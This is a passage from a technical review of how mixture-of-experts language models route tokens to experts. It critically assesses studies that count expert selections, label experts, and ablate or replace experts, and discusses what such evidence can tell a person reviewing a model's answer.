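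This account can explain the earlier counts. In the first layers, a token's vector mostly reflects which token it is, which would produce OpenMoE's sorting by token. Attention then mixes in the context. In gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, the word "apple" reached mostly the same first-layer experts in an everyday text and in a programming text, but the overlap shrank in later layers. *Layer-wise MoE Routing Locality under Shared-Prefix Code Generation* (2026) reports a matching result for different tokens that follow the same opening text. Their experts overlapped by about 0.09 in the input layer and 0.22 in a middle layer, which is 14 times chance. That study suggests that OpenMoE's developers missed the effect of context because they didn't separate the layers. But the developers say they saw no significant differences across layers, so the better explanation may be the one Wang,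 Hayou and Nalisnick prefer, that OpenMoE had too little training.

Routing patterns by subject follow in the same way. Among 100 general web texts and 100 maths texts, pairs with similar average vectors used similar experts, and pairs from different collections tended to be less similar. *Towards an empirical understanding of MoE design choices* (2024) tested models that routed whole passages rather than tokens, and found that a frozen router sorted topics about as weakly as a trained one. This is expected if the sorting comes from the vectors.

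### How load balancing hides a subject

Proposition 2 concerns the penalty on uneven use of the experts. Write each token's vector as hᵢ = μ + ξᵢ, where μ is what all the tokens have in common and ξᵢ is what is particular to one of them. The proposition states that a router which nearly minimizes the penalty must satisfy

Pμ ≈ c · (1, 1, …, 1)

so that the common part adds the same number c to every expert's score. Adding a constant to all the scores changes neither their ranking nor the softmax weights, so the common part has no influence on the routing. The reason is easy to see. If μ raised expert 5's score more than the others', every token would lean toward expert 5, and the penalty would push back. The derivation assumes that the scores are small and that balancing is the only goal, so real models should show only part of the effect.

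What the tokens have in common depends on the batch. In a batch of purely medical text, being medical is part of μ, and the penalty trains the router to ignore it. In a large mixed batch, it belongs to ξᵢ and can guide the routing. This expresses Lasy and colleagues' argument about small batches mathematically, and the practical evidence agrees with it. *Demons in the Detail* (2025) reports that experts specialized by domain when engineers balanced the load over the whole batch, but not when they balanced it over small pieces of the batch. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) also reports more specialization across The Pile when the load was balanced per batch rather than per sequence. Whether a model appears to have a medical expert can therefore depend on an engineering setting chosen for other reasons.

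The direct evidence for Proposition 2 is weaker. In gpt-oss-20b, the tokens' vectors grow more alike with depth, but after layer 11 the router's scores do not, and the router responds only weakly to the direction the vectors share. The router in Trinity Mini, a model trained without the penalty, does not suppress the shared direction in this way. But Trinity Mini's vectors don't grow more alike with depth, and its makers used a different optimization method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the penalty.

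### Cases where routing defies the subject

Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick examined whether texts on the same topic use the same experts. They took solutions that 60 language models had written to 30 problems from a 2025 maths competition and ran them through three MoE models. For each solution, they found the smallest set of experts that accounted for 80 percent of the selections. They measured the overlap between two sets as the number of experts in both divided by the number in at least one, so two sets of 20 that share 15 experts overlap by 15/25, or 60 percent.

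Routing overlapped by about 60 percent between different models' solutions to the same problem, no more than between one model's solutions to different problems. The overlap was much higher between two attempts by the same model at the same problem. Which model wrote a text therefore affected routing about as much as which problem the text solved. All the texts were competition maths, so the result doesn't show that routing is independent of subject.

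Another test tracked routing through both the prompt and the answer. The researchers gave Ling-mini, an MoE model trained to follow instructions, pairs of related requests, such as explaining one concept in plain language and in mathematical language. While processing the prompts, the model used nearly the same experts for both requests in a pair. During the answers, routing stayed similar for some pairs and diverged sharply for others, and the prompt routing did not predict which. The test used only three pairs, so it shows that similar prompt routing can precede different answer routing, but not how often this happens.

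gpt-oss-20b used almost exactly the same experts in its deep layers when reading a difficult exam question as when reading an encyclopedia passage on the history of Wimbledon. In each of the last two layers, the researchers then kept only the 12 of 32 experts that the model had used most on a single handwritten paragraph. Prediction error rose by less than 10 percent on prompts about four topics, but substantially on answers.

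Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick suspect that the last layers were already preparing the opening of the answer, which in gpt-oss-20b looks much the same for any prompt. ERNIE-4.5, which doesn't write out its reasoning first, showed no comparable collapse in routing, and removing the chat formatting reduced the collapse in gpt-oss-20b. Near-identical routing is therefore not a general property of deep layers. But where it occurs, someone who counted selections only on prompts could find no trace of subject in a layer where expert selection varies by subject while the model is answering.

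### A committee for every subject

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, used a method called COMMITTEEAUDIT to look for groups of experts that are active whatever the subject. They sorted the 57 subjects of MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, into nine domains and ran the questions through OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B, recording the router's weights at the last token. In each layer, they listed the k experts with the highest average weight in each domain. The lists for two domains overlapped by 0.87 on average in all three models. Two lists of eight that share seven experts contain nine distinct experts, which gives an overlap of 7/9, or 0.78, so two domains typically shared seven or all eight.

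From the experts on more than 80 percent of the lists, the researchers picked the one to five with the best combinations of high and stable rank and called them the standing committee. In one layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, four of the 64 experts received 70.5 percent of the routing weight. The paper's abstract says that the committee "consistently captures the majority of routing mass", but it receives more than half the weight in only 15 of the 90 layers across the three models. It never does so in OLMoE, where its share peaks at 44 percent, which is still large for three experts.

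Using the last token may account for some of the overlap, because multiple-choice prompts usually end in the same few words and the model is always about to produce a letter. Bandarkar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Multilingual Routing in Mixture-of-Experts*, averaged over whole passages instead of using the last token because routing varies so much from one token to the next.

Wang, Xu and colleagues repeated their analysis of DeepSeek-V2-Lite on ordinary web text in ten languages, sorted into four groups. Small committees appeared again, with 12 to 66 percent of the weight, but their members were mostly different. In the 14 layers they report, eight of the 28 places on the web-text committees went to experts that were also on the exam committee for the same layer, compared with about one expected by chance. Membership also depends on k. When the researchers changed it from 8 to 6 in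 OLMoE, only 39 percent of the original members remained.

The committees do seem to receive particular tokens. Words such as "which", "suppose", "the" and "in" repeatedly went to the same members across domains, while technical terms were spread over many experts. *A Closer Look into Mixture-of-Experts in Large Language Models* (2024) had already noted that in some layers of a DeepSeek model, most tokens in a short prompt selected the same expert. Such experts make routing records harder to use, because sorting a record by weight tends to put the committee first, and its members are the least useful for distinguishing one input from another.

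### Evidence of structure

Languages give the clearest evidence that routing follows categories people recognize. Bandarkar and colleagues used translations of the same passages into 12 languages, so differences in content could not explain differences in routing. They averaged the router's weights over each passage and measured the distance between that average and the English version's. In four models, the distance was large in the first and last layers and small in between, although OLMoE, trained almost entirely on English, showed this U-shape clearly only for French and Chinese. The middle layers seem to handle content similarly across languages.

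In those layers, the models scored higher on reading comprehension in languages whose routing was closer to that of English. The correlation between routing distance from English and comprehension ran from −0.80 to −0.95 in OLMoE and from −0.40 to −0.60 in gpt-oss-20b. A third factor, such as the amount of training data, could produce this correlation, since a model trained on little Bambara will probably both score poorly in it and route it differently from English. Bandarkar and colleagues therefore then steered the routers.

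Routing for medicine and maths differed most from routing for general text in the middle layers, the opposite of the pattern for languages, but the effect was weaker. Bandarkar and colleagues also listed the experts whose share rose by more than 30 percentage points on a subject and those whose share rose that much on a foreign language, and found no expert on both lists. They regard this as strong evidence that the models separate language from subject skills. The separation is probably real, but few experts pass such a strict threshold, so the lack of overlap is less surprising. The medical and maths texts were also instructions, while the general text was not, so some of the "subject" experts may respond to the format.

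In *MoE Lens*, Chaudhari, Gulati and colleagues (2026) counted how often each expert was selected in DeepSeekMoE, which selects six of the 64 routed experts in a layer for each token. Even routing would send 9.4 percent of tokens to each expert. For any one kind of text, only a few experts rose well above that baseline, and those few handled more than half of the routing. *MoE Lens* also argues that the top-weighted expert accounts for nearly all of the six experts' combined effect. Adding only that expert's output to the token's running vector gave almost the same vector as adding all six, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.95 (1 means the vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular).

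This similarity is weak evidence, because both sides of the comparison contain the running vector. Suppose the running vector has length 10, the top expert adds a vector of length 1 at right angles to it, and the other five together add a vector of length 3 at right angles to both. The sum with only the top expert and the sum with all six have a cosine similarity of 0.96, although the other five contributed three times as much as the top one. Without the running vector, the similarity falls to 0.32. Better evidence for the claim is that perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by only 5 percent when the model used one routed expert instead of six. But DeepSeekMoE also has two shared experts that process every token, which may have made up for some of the loss.

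Nikolic, Oguz and Psaltis (2025), in *Exploring Expert Specialization through Unsupervised Training in Sparse Mixture of Experts*, could see what experts had learned more directly because they worked with pictures. They trained a small network to compress and redraw 350,000 sketches of faces, eyes, cats, snowflakes and pencils, with a router choosing which expert did the redrawing. The router was not given the categories, yet its choices had a correlation of 0.80 with them. But it sent cats that looked like faces to the face expert, and a version with 23 active experts had separate ones for horizontal and vertical pencils. The best version, with seven experts, also redrew the sketches more accurately than a network whose five experts had been assigned the five human categories, with an error of 15.7 against 16.6.

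Nikolic and colleagues also found that a simple classifier given the compressed picture could predict the expert 93.4 percent of the time, but the human category only 85.1 percent of the time. We should expect some gap, because the router chooses the expert from that same compressed picture. The study shows that learned routing can come close to human categories when the data fall into a few distinct groups, but general text has no comparably short list of categories.

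### What a count can support

A count of selections measures association, which can be strong. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick cite security research that treats expert selections as a channel through which a user's query could leak. But the usual count gives the chance that an expert is active when the subject is medicine. A reader of a routing record wants the reverse, the chance that the subject is medicine when the expert is active. Suppose an expert is active on 60 percent of medical tokens and 10 percent of all others, and that 2 percent of all tokens are medical. Out of 1,000 tokens, the expert will handle 12 medical ones and 98 others. It is six times as likely to be active on a medical token, but 89 percent of the tokens it handles are not medical.

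A count of the inputs that reach an expert also doesn't show what the expert does with them, so attempts to describe each expert, such as those of Herbst and colleagues, need evidence about its output as well.

Muennighoff and colleagues point out that an expert with a share of zero on some body of text could be removed without affecting the model's performance on that text. This is the one causal conclusion that a count supports. A high share does not show that removing the expert would hurt performance, since a selected expert may contribute almost nothing or be easy to replace.

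## Studies that try to describe what each expert does

Researchers often find that single neurons, the smallest parts of a neural network, respond to several unrelated things, which makes them hard to describe. One neuron in an image classifier responded to both the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Such a unit is called *polysemantic*, while a unit that responds to only one thing is *monosemantic*. Two studies from 2026 disagree about which term fits the experts in MoE models. Herbst and colleagues concluded that an expert usually has one narrow task, while Lasy and colleagues concluded that it handles a collection of unrelated features. Both teams studied OLMoE and examined some of the same layers.

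### How a network stores more features than it has neurons

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features of its input than it has neurons by letting the features overlap. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained a tiny network to store five features in two numbers and then recover them. The network kept only the two most important features when features were often present together, but when each was absent 90 percent of the time, it stored all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

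This arrangement causes interference. Neighbouring corners are 72 degrees apart, so a feature of strength 1 produces a false reading of 0.31 on each neighbour, which the network can filter out as too faint. But if two features that are not neighbours occur together, each reads only 0.19, while the absent feature between them reads 0.62. Features can therefore share neurons with little error if they rarely occur together.

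Some experts must handle more than one feature of text. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) points out that a network with more features than neurons cannot give every feature its own neuron. Lasy and colleagues apply the same counting argument to experts, since a typical layer has between 8 and 128 of them and text contains far more topics, constructions and formats.

To separate overlapping features, researchers train a second network called a *sparse autoencoder*. It learns a long list of directions and is trained to reproduce each vector accurately as a sum of a few of them. Each direction is a candidate feature. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* split a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features, including separate ones for DNA sequences, legal language and Hebrew text. The autoencoders that Lasy and colleagues trained on OLMoE have 32,768 features, of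 which 32 are active for any one token.

### Cleaner neurons inside the experts

Herbst and colleagues first studied the neurons inside each expert (1,024 per expert in OLMoE). They used *k-sparse probing*, which tests how many neurons are needed to detect a concept, such as whether a token is part of a superscript in a formula. The method finds the k neurons whose average activity differs most between tokens with the concept and tokens without it, then trains a simple classifier on those neurons alone. If one neuron works about as well as 64, that neuron tracks the concept by itself.

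The classifier's score is F1, which combines precision (the share of its "yes" answers that are right) with recall (the share of true cases it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

The team tested 58 concepts, ranging from parts of speech to comments in computer code, on six MoE models and six *dense* models, in which every parameter runs on every token. With a single neuron, the MoE models often came close to their best score, and their lead over the dense models was widest. OLMoE, which uses about one billion parameters per token, beat a seven-billion-parameter dense model from the same family. Models with sparser routing also scored higher. Qwen3-30B-A3B, which selects 8 of 128 experts, did better than Mixtral, which selects 2 of 8.

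However, the design favours the MoE models. For each concept, the team trained a probe on every layer of a dense model and on every expert in every layer of an MoE model, then kept the best result. That meant choosing from 32 probes for the seven-billion-parameter dense model, 256 for Mixtral, 1,024 for OLMoE and 6,144 for Qwen3. The best of 6,144 results will tend to beat the best of 256 even if the typical neuron is no cleaner, so the number of probes may account for part of the trend with sparsity.

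Luck also affects the experts' scores more, because an expert's probes use only the tokens that the router sends to it. The team started with 5,000 tokens per concept and kept a quarter for testing, which gives 1,250 test tokens for a dense layer. An average Qwen3 expert receives one token in 16, which would leave it about 78. This filtering can also make the task easier. If 95 percent of the tokens reaching an expert have the concept, a probe that labels every token as having it gets an F1 of 0.97. The paper describes balancing the tokens before the filtering but not after it. The advantage of MoE neurons is probably real, since it appeared across most of the concepts, but these problems make its size uncertain.

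The inference from neurons to experts is weaker. Herbst and colleagues reason that an expert should have a coherent overall task if its neurons are clean and it receives only related tokens. But 1,024 clean neurons could track 1,024 unrelated concepts. Lasy and colleagues similarly object that an expert may represent each of its features cleanly even if the router sends it unrelated features.

### Labels written by a language model

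To describe whole experts, Herbst and colleagues ran two million tokens of The Pile through each model in 32-token passages. For each expert, they ranked the passages by the expert's largest contribution to any one token, measured as routing weight times the length of the expert's output vector, and kept the top 40. A language model read 20 of these passages, along with the words the expert's output most favoured where its contribution was largest, and wrote a label of 3 to 12 words. A language model acting as scorer then read the label and 20 other passages, ten from the expert's top 40 and ten in which other experts had been active, and judged which passages fitted the label.

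The study covered eight layers of OLMoE and three layers each of ERNIE-4.5 and Qwen3. Most labels had an F1 above 0.8, and many of Qwen3's exceeded 0.9. These scores are less impressive than they look, because a scorer that marks every passage as positive gets an F1 of 0.67 when half of them are.

A more serious problem is that the passages came only from each expert's peaks. OLMoE runs an eighth of its experts on each token, so an average expert handles about 250,000 of the two million tokens. Its label and the test of that label both depend on 40 peaks, or about one in every 6,250 tokens it handles. A high score is good evidence that the label fits the expert's peaks, but almost no evidence that it fits the other tokens the expert handles.

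Herbst and colleagues published failures that show a label can be too narrow even for the peaks. For one OLMoE expert, "i.e." appeared in 11 of the 20 passages, and the label described the completion of common abbreviations. In other passages, the expert helped complete "jungle", "Nissen" and the beginnings of file paths. The scorer accepted only three of the ten positive passages. Another expert favoured ordinary verbs after words such as "can" and "to", but the language model labelled it as predicting verbs of achievement because of a few passages with "defeat" and "dominate". The scorer therefore rejected passages with "pull" and "call", and accepted only one of the ten positive passages.

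Even an accurate label may fail to distinguish one expert from another. In one layer of ERNIE-4.5, one expert is labeled "Mid-word syllables in proper nouns and technical terms" and another "Mid-word tokens within proper nouns, scientific terms, and specialized identifiers". A reader couldn't tell from these labels what would change if one expert did the other's work. A few labels combine things with no obvious connection, such as the preposition "for" and digits in mathematical expressions.

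### The trigger-and-target test

Herbst and colleagues recognized that a label can fit an expert that has no effect on the output. They therefore chose ten random experts from each of three OLMoE layers and had a language model write 20 new test cases for each expert, using only its label. Each case had a trigger word, where the expert should be active, and a target word that the expert should make more likely. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the trigger was the second "the" and the target was "room".

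The team then used direct logit attribution to estimate how much each expert in the layer contributed to the target word's score. This method multiplies an expert's output by the vector the model uses to score the target word, after approximately correcting for the model's final rescaling step. In most cases, the labeled expert ranked first or among the top eight of the 64 experts. On prompts written for other experts, the model did not select the labeled expert in 80 percent of cases.

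This is the best evidence that the labels predict something, because the test cases were new. But a place in the top eight is weaker evidence than it seems, because only eight experts run for each token, and any of them that pushes toward the target at all will rank in the top eight. Only a first place is stronger evidence than that. The comparison with other prompts is also an easy test, since an expert with an average load doesn't run on 87.5 percent of tokens anyway.

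The paper says the test captures "the true causal mechanics" of the model, but the team did not remove any experts to see what changed. Direct logit attribution measures how an expert's output contributes directly to the final scores and ignores what later layers did with that output. That may be a large omission for an expert in layer 4 of a 16-layer model. The method also cannot show what would have happened without the expert, because another expert might have raised the target's score just as much.

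Every test case was also based on the expert's label, so the test could not reveal functions that the label left out. For example, an expert that closed brackets and completed Dutch surnames would get a perfect score if its label mentioned only brackets.

### One narrow task or many unrelated features

Herbst and colleagues call experts "fine-grained task experts". One expert in OLMoE's last layer favours the braces that close mathematical expressions in LaTeX, a typesetting language. Another mostly receives common words such as "and", "of" and "into", but makes the model more likely to output role-playing-game terms such as "raid" and "spell". Someone who counted only its input tokens would probably have called it an expert in function words, because those counts don't show its effect on the output.

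Herbst and colleagues also tried to measure how narrow such tasks are. They sorted the model's vocabulary into 10 to 5,000 clusters and compared the words each expert favours with the average for its layer. A score of 0 means the same mix of clusters, and 1 means no overlap. The LaTeX expert scored 0.05 with ten clusters and 0.35 with 5,000. Scores in OLMoE's later layers also rose with the number of clusters, so the team concluded that the experts there perform precise operations rather than cover broad domains.

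Part of the rise is arithmetic, because merging clusters can hide a difference between two mixes of words but can't create one. The low score with ten clusters counts against a broad specialty, but it doesn't establish a single narrow one. An expert that favoured injury words, names of circuit parts and code punctuation could also look average across ten broad clusters and very unusual across 5,000 small ones.

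Lasy and colleagues think most experts are like this, and call the idea the *superposed specialization hypothesis*. Under the rival *domain specialization hypothesis*, related features that together form a domain, such as anatomy, diseases and medical procedures, go to the same expert.

Lasy and colleagues expect superposed specialization because of interference as well as load balancing in small batches. Features that rarely occur together can share neurons with little confusion, so training should favour an expert that handles bruises and diodes over one that handles bruises and fractures. This is a reasonable analogy with the pentagon, but they do not derive it for a router. Similar vectors also tend to share experts, which works against such pairings of unrelated features.

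Their experiment starts from the margin by which the router selects an expert:

margin = the expert's score − the k-th highest score among the other experts

They estimated how much each sparse autoencoder feature adds to this margin and took the 20 features that most distinguish the tokens the expert receives from those it doesn't. A language model described each feature, and the team sorted the descriptions by meaning into about 50 clusters. Twenty features from one coherent domain should fall into a single cluster. Features drawn at random would occupy, on average,

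50 × (1 − (49/50)²⁰) ≈ 16.6 clusters.

The averages were 10.8 in OLMoE's last layer and 11.3 in a late layer of gpt-oss-20b. These are about a third of the way from chance (16.6) to a single domain (1), so the experts have a fair amount of coherence, though Lasy and colleagues describe the averages as slightly below chance. Both reference points are rough. Medicine could easily fill several of the 50 clusters, so even a true medical expert might not score 1. The chance figure assumes clusters of equal size, and unequal ones would lower it. The result makes pure domain experts very unlikely, but experts could still be partly organized by theme.

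The clusters group features by topic, so an expert whose features fall in several clusters may still perform a single operation. For example, an expert that closed brackets in LaTeX, computer code and legal citations would occupy several clusters. Lasy and colleagues raise this possibility, asking whether a router groups tokens that mean similar things or tokens that need similar processing, but leave it for future work.

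### Longer descriptions and harder tests

RouterInterp, which Lasy and colleagues built on this idea, describes an expert from its 45 most predictive features. For each feature, the method gives a language model passages where the feature is active and the router selects the expert, and passages where the feature is active but the router does not select it. The language model then writes one description of all the patterns. For expert 2 in a middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, the description covers injuries such as bruises, code and scientific notation, the ends of brand names, and electronic components such as diodes.

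A second language model used each description to predict which of 100 passages contained a token routed to the expert; 15 did. The average F1 on gpt-oss-20b was 0.49, compared with 0.30 for a method that looks up the 100 tokens most often routed to the expert. On OLMoE, the figures were 0.60 and 0.34. Accepting every passage would give 0.26. A language model that saw whole passages without the grouping by feature reached 0.42 on gpt-oss-20b, so the features account for some of the gain.

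At these scores, the descriptions are useful but far from complete. For one version of the method on gpt-oss-20b, precision averaged 0.47 and recall 0.64. In a test of 100 passages, a description with those scores would fit about ten of the 15 in which the expert was active and about 11 of the 85 in which it was not. The descriptions also get longer roughly in proportion to the number of features, so gaining accuracy means giving up the short names that made experts seem easy to interpret.

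### How both results can hold for the same model

Lasy and colleagues also used their own test to evaluate the labeling method of Herbst and colleagues. It scored 0.38 on gpt-oss-20b and 0.31 on OLMoE. On OLMoE, it did worse than the token lookup, and 19 percent of the experts scored exactly zero. Herbst and colleagues, however, had reported scores above 0.8 for most experts, including those in OLMoE.

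The two tests differ in the share of positive passages, where those passages come from, and how strictly the scorer judges a match. To see how much the first two differences matter, suppose a label fits 80 percent of the passages that activate an expert most strongly, 30 percent of the ordinary passages in which the expert is active, and 20 percent of passages in which it is inactive.

| Positive passages | Positives and negatives | F1 |
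|---|---|---|
| Expert's strongest | 10 and 10 | 0.80 |
| Expert's strongest | 15 and 85 | 0.55 |
| Ordinary | 15 and 85 | 0.25 |

The label is the same in every row, so scores of 0.80 on one test and 0.25 on the other do not necessarily contradict each other. For example, the LaTeX expert's label earned a perfect F1 of 1.0, but Herbst and colleagues also report that the expert "receives all kinds of tokens", and it is in the layer where Lasy and colleagues found an average of 10.8 clusters per expert.

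The methods also differ in that RouterInterp describes when the router selects an expert, while the shorter labels describe when the expert's output is largest. The LaTeX expert's label covers nearly all of its contribution if the expert returns vectors close to zero on everything except LaTeX, but leaves out much of it if the expert returns sizable vectors elsewhere. Neither study reports how much of an expert's total contribution comes from the inputs its label describes.

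Data on individual neurons suggest that many experts contribute substantially in several domains. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) scored every neuron in six models by the size of its contribution, including the routing weight, on text from domains such as medicine, maths, code and Chinese. They listed the top 6.25 percent of neurons in each layer for each domain. Lists from two samples of the same domain overlapped by 58 to 74 percent, and lists from different domains by 15 to 24 percent, compared with about 6 percent by chance.

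For a given domain, 13 to 23 percent of the experts held 66 to 83 percent of the neurons important only to that domain. Routing to these experts was 4 to 26 percentage points higher for that domain than for others. But the same experts also held neurons for other domains, so medical text can reach some experts more often than others without any of them being the medical expert. Task format matters too, since lists for multiple-choice questions and for ordinary generated text in the same category overlapped by only 35 percent.

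Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026), in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths*, look for meaning across layers instead. They recorded the top expert for each token in nine consecutive layers of gpt-oss-20b and grouped tokens that followed the same path. One group contained "overseas" and two Chinese words with the same meaning, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). In Qwen3, a colon took visibly different paths in computer code, before a list and in a time of day.

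These groups are much more coherent than the tokens that reach a single expert, as expected, because sharing a path is a strict condition. With 32 experts in each of nine layers, there are about 35 trillion possible paths, and the sample had ten million tokens. Tokens that share a path have had the same top expert in all nine layers, so their vectors are probably similar. A path may therefore be a good indicator of the kind of token the model is processing, but the groups do not show what the nine experts did to that token.

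### An experiment that could decide

One could draw a random sample from all the tokens routed to the LaTeX expert and add up the lengths of its contributions inside and outside LaTeX. This would show whether the label covers most of what the expert adds or only its largest contributions. Comparing the words the expert favours in each context would help with the other open question. If it favours closing marks in code and legal citations too, it performs one operation on varied material. If it favours words for diodes in one context and surnames in another, its tasks are unrelated.

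To decide whether the short label is nearly complete or the expert does several unrelated jobs, researchers would need to switch the expert off and measure prediction errors on LaTeX, on each of the other contexts in its RouterInterp description, and on unrelated text. Errors should rise mainly on LaTeX in the first case and in several of the listed contexts in the second. If errors didn't rise at all, the result would be hard to interpret, because the remaining experts might have taken over.

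The experiment would also need a comparison with switching off other experts, since removing almost any working part can do some damage. *Knowledge Localization in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs Using Cross-Lingual Inconsistency* (2026) makes this kind of comparison. For each factual question, it identifies the experts that seem responsible for the answer, lowers their router scores to the minimum so that the model selects others, and compares the result with switching off the same number of randomly chosen experts.

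### What a label can support in a single case

Suppose gpt-oss-20b recommends the wrong drug dose for a patient with bruising, and the routing record lists expert 2. The *overseer*, the person who has to approve or correct the answer, might read "injuries" in the expert's description and conclude that the model drew on medical knowledge. If the expert was active on the word "bruised", the overseer can reasonably infer that the injury feature helped select it. If it was active on the number in the dose, the feature for scientific notation is at least as likely to have helped select it. In either case, the description doesn't show that the expert affected the dose.

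At a recall of 0.64, an expert's description also fails to cover about a third of the passages in which the expert is active, even though it lists many patterns. An expert's inactivity also gives the overseer only weak evidence that the model didn't do the kind of work its label describes, because another expert with nearly the same label may have done it.

A label that describes an expert's inputs mostly repeats what the overseer can already see in the text. A label that describes its outputs can add information, for example that the expert tends to favour game terms after the word "and". But anyone with access to the model can calculate which words the expert favoured in the case under review, and this is better evidence than a label based on other passages.

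Herbst and colleagues warn about "overtrusting labels", because a short description of an expert can hide the influence of the particular prompt or of quirks in the dataset. They recommend checking labels by removing experts and testing on unfamiliar kinds of text. They also advise against relying on interpretability alone to guarantee safety.

One of their own labels could mislead an overseer. An OLMoE expert has the label "Proper names and locations from non-Western cultures, especially Asian and African", with an F1 of 0.88. An auditor who saw this expert active on a job application might suspect that the model was considering the applicant's ethnicity. When Herbst and colleagues examined the expert more closely, they concluded that it detects spelling patterns such as "iy", "awa" and "uru". One of the passages that activated it most strongly was a notice from the financial website GuruFocus.com.

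## Experiments that remove or replace the active expert

Researchers can test whether an expert affected an answer in three main ways. *Zeroing* an expert, the usual form of ablation, deletes its output at one token and leaves the rest of the layer unchanged. *Forcing* an expert means raising its router score until the router selects it, which displaces another expert. Researchers can also lower the score to block an expert, and the next in line then takes its place. The third way is to change the router's input, for instance by switching off an earlier attention head, and let the router select experts based on the altered input.

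Zeroing an expert's output shows whether the model needed that expert in that case. Forcing the model to use an expert shows whether that expert can shift the output in some direction, which may be true even of an expert the model never needed. Changing the router's input shows what drives the selection, but the altered vector usually reaches the experts too, so a change in the answer may not be due to the selection.

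### An audit of routing statistics

Engineers who want a smaller MoE model often delete the experts that look least important in routing statistics. Engmann and colleagues tested whether such statistics identify the experts that matter. They examined four: how often the router selects an expert, its average routing weight when selected, the average size of its activations, and how much they vary.

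They measured damage as a rise in *loss*, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the token that actually comes next. At 200 positions in encyclopedia text, they ranked the active experts by one statistic, zeroed the top-ranked expert and recorded the rise in loss. They then restored it and did the same with the bottom-ranked expert. If the statistic tracks importance, zeroing the top-ranked expert should do more damage. Four statistics in five layers of three models (OLMoE, Qwen1.5-MoE and DeepSeek-V2-Lite) gave 60 comparisons, each summarized as

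d = average difference in damage ÷ standard deviation of the differences

With 20 comparisons per model, some will look significant by luck. The team therefore required a p-value below 0.05/20 = 0.0025 and confirmation by a second test that is less sensitive to extreme values. None of the 60 comparisons met both requirements. The largest effect, a d of 0.222 in the last layer of Qwen1.5-MoE, passed the first test but had a p-value of 0.036 on the second.

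These statistics are averages over a whole body of text. Engmann and colleagues repeated the test using the weight each expert received at the token in question, which a routing record with weights includes. This weight predicted damage only in OLMoE's last layer, with a d of 0.231. If the differences followed a bell curve, the expert with the highest weight would have mattered more than the one with the lowest at about 59 percent of positions. In the other two models, d never exceeded 0.124.

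The OLMoE result does not firmly establish that the design could detect a real effect, though the team treats it as proof. Its p-value on the second test was 0.019, above the 0.01 threshold for this part of the study, so it would fail the same rule that eliminated the result with d = 0.222.

The published figures also suggest a weak relationship rather than none. The effect is positive in 44 of the 60 comparisons, when chance would give about 30. For the size of an expert's activations, it is positive in 14 of 15. The comparisons are not fully independent, but results this uneven seem unlikely to be luck. However, the average d for activation size is only about 0.065. On the same bell-curve assumption, activation size would identify the more important of the two experts about 53 times in 100, which is little help in explaining a single answer.

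Engmann and colleagues caution that their audit does not show that shrinking a model by deleting experts fails, because they zeroed one expert at one position, whereas engineers delete experts at every position and then retrain the model. All three models run only 6.7 to 12.5 percent of their experts on each token, and the statistics may work better in models with fewer, larger experts, such as Mixtral. With 200 positions per comparison, the audit cannot establish that any effect is exactly zero.

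### How much a layer can lose

The same team also zeroed several experts at once, in one layer at a time. At 500 positions in OLMoE, they removed the highest-weighted expert, then the top two, and so on up to seven of the eight. The table gives the average rise in loss for four of the six layers they tested.

| Experts removed | Layer 0 | Layer 7 | Layer 9 | Layer 15 (last) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
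| 1 | 0.009 | 0.009 | 0.029 | 0.082 |
| 2 | 0.013 | 0.016 | 0.060 | 0.155 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.073 | 0.290 |
| 7 | 0.028 | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.431 |

A rise of 0.083 cuts the probability of the correct token by about 8 percent, and a rise of 0.431 cuts it by about 35 percent. In the layers tested up to layer 9, removing seven of the eight experts therefore had little effect on an average prediction. Removing one expert from the last layer did as much damage as removing seven from layer 9.

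Even in the last layer, removing seven experts barely raised the loss at most positions, with a median rise below 0.02. But at the worst 5 percent of positions, the loss rose by at least 2.6, enough to divide the probability of the correct token by about 14.

A layer can lose most of its experts only if the other layers keep theirs. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding Knowledge Attribution in Mixture-of-Experts*, tested OLMoE on factual questions with fewer experts running. With one expert active, the right answer was among the model's ten most likely words for only 15 to 19 percent of questions. This rose to 81 percent with three experts and 83 percent with four.

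Scrambling the router gives similar results. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Routing Drift Alone Does Not Diagnose Failure in Merged MoE LLMs*, shuffled the router's scores among the experts in versions of OLMoE and then restored the original selections. Restoring them raised performance on a science exam by 27 to 33 percentage points when every layer had been shuffled, and by 12 to 15 points when four layers had. Shuffling one layer caused no consistent loss.

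Engmann and colleagues infer that methods for shrinking models succeed because removing almost any expert from an early layer does little harm, so the statistic used to choose experts hardly matters. This is plausible when only a few experts are removed. But they removed experts from one layer at one position, and the results for whole models suggest that small losses in many layers add up to a large one.

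A layer tolerates substitutions partly because different combinations of experts can produce nearly the same output. Wang and colleagues studied merged models, made by combining the parameters of several specialized models. Merging changed 27 to 54 percent of the expert selections. The newly selected experts' outputs were almost unrelated to those of the experts they replaced, with a cosine similarity below 0.1. Yet the weighted sums from the old and new selections pointed in nearly the same direction, with a similarity of 0.90 to 0.98. Much of this similarity comes from experts common to both selections, but random selections with the same overlap scored 0.11 to 0.15 lower. The size of a routing change also barely predicted whether restoring the old selection would improve the next prediction. Finding different experts in two routing records therefore isn't enough to conclude that the layer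 produced a substantially different output.

### Single experts that mattered

Ternovtsii and Bilak (2026), in *Geometric Routing Enables Causal Expert Control in Mixture of Experts*, found much larger effects in a small language model of their own. The model has about 80 million parameters and eight layers, each with 1,024 experts, of which it selects four at a time. Each expert is minimal: it measures the token's vector along one direction and adds a multiple of one fixed vector.

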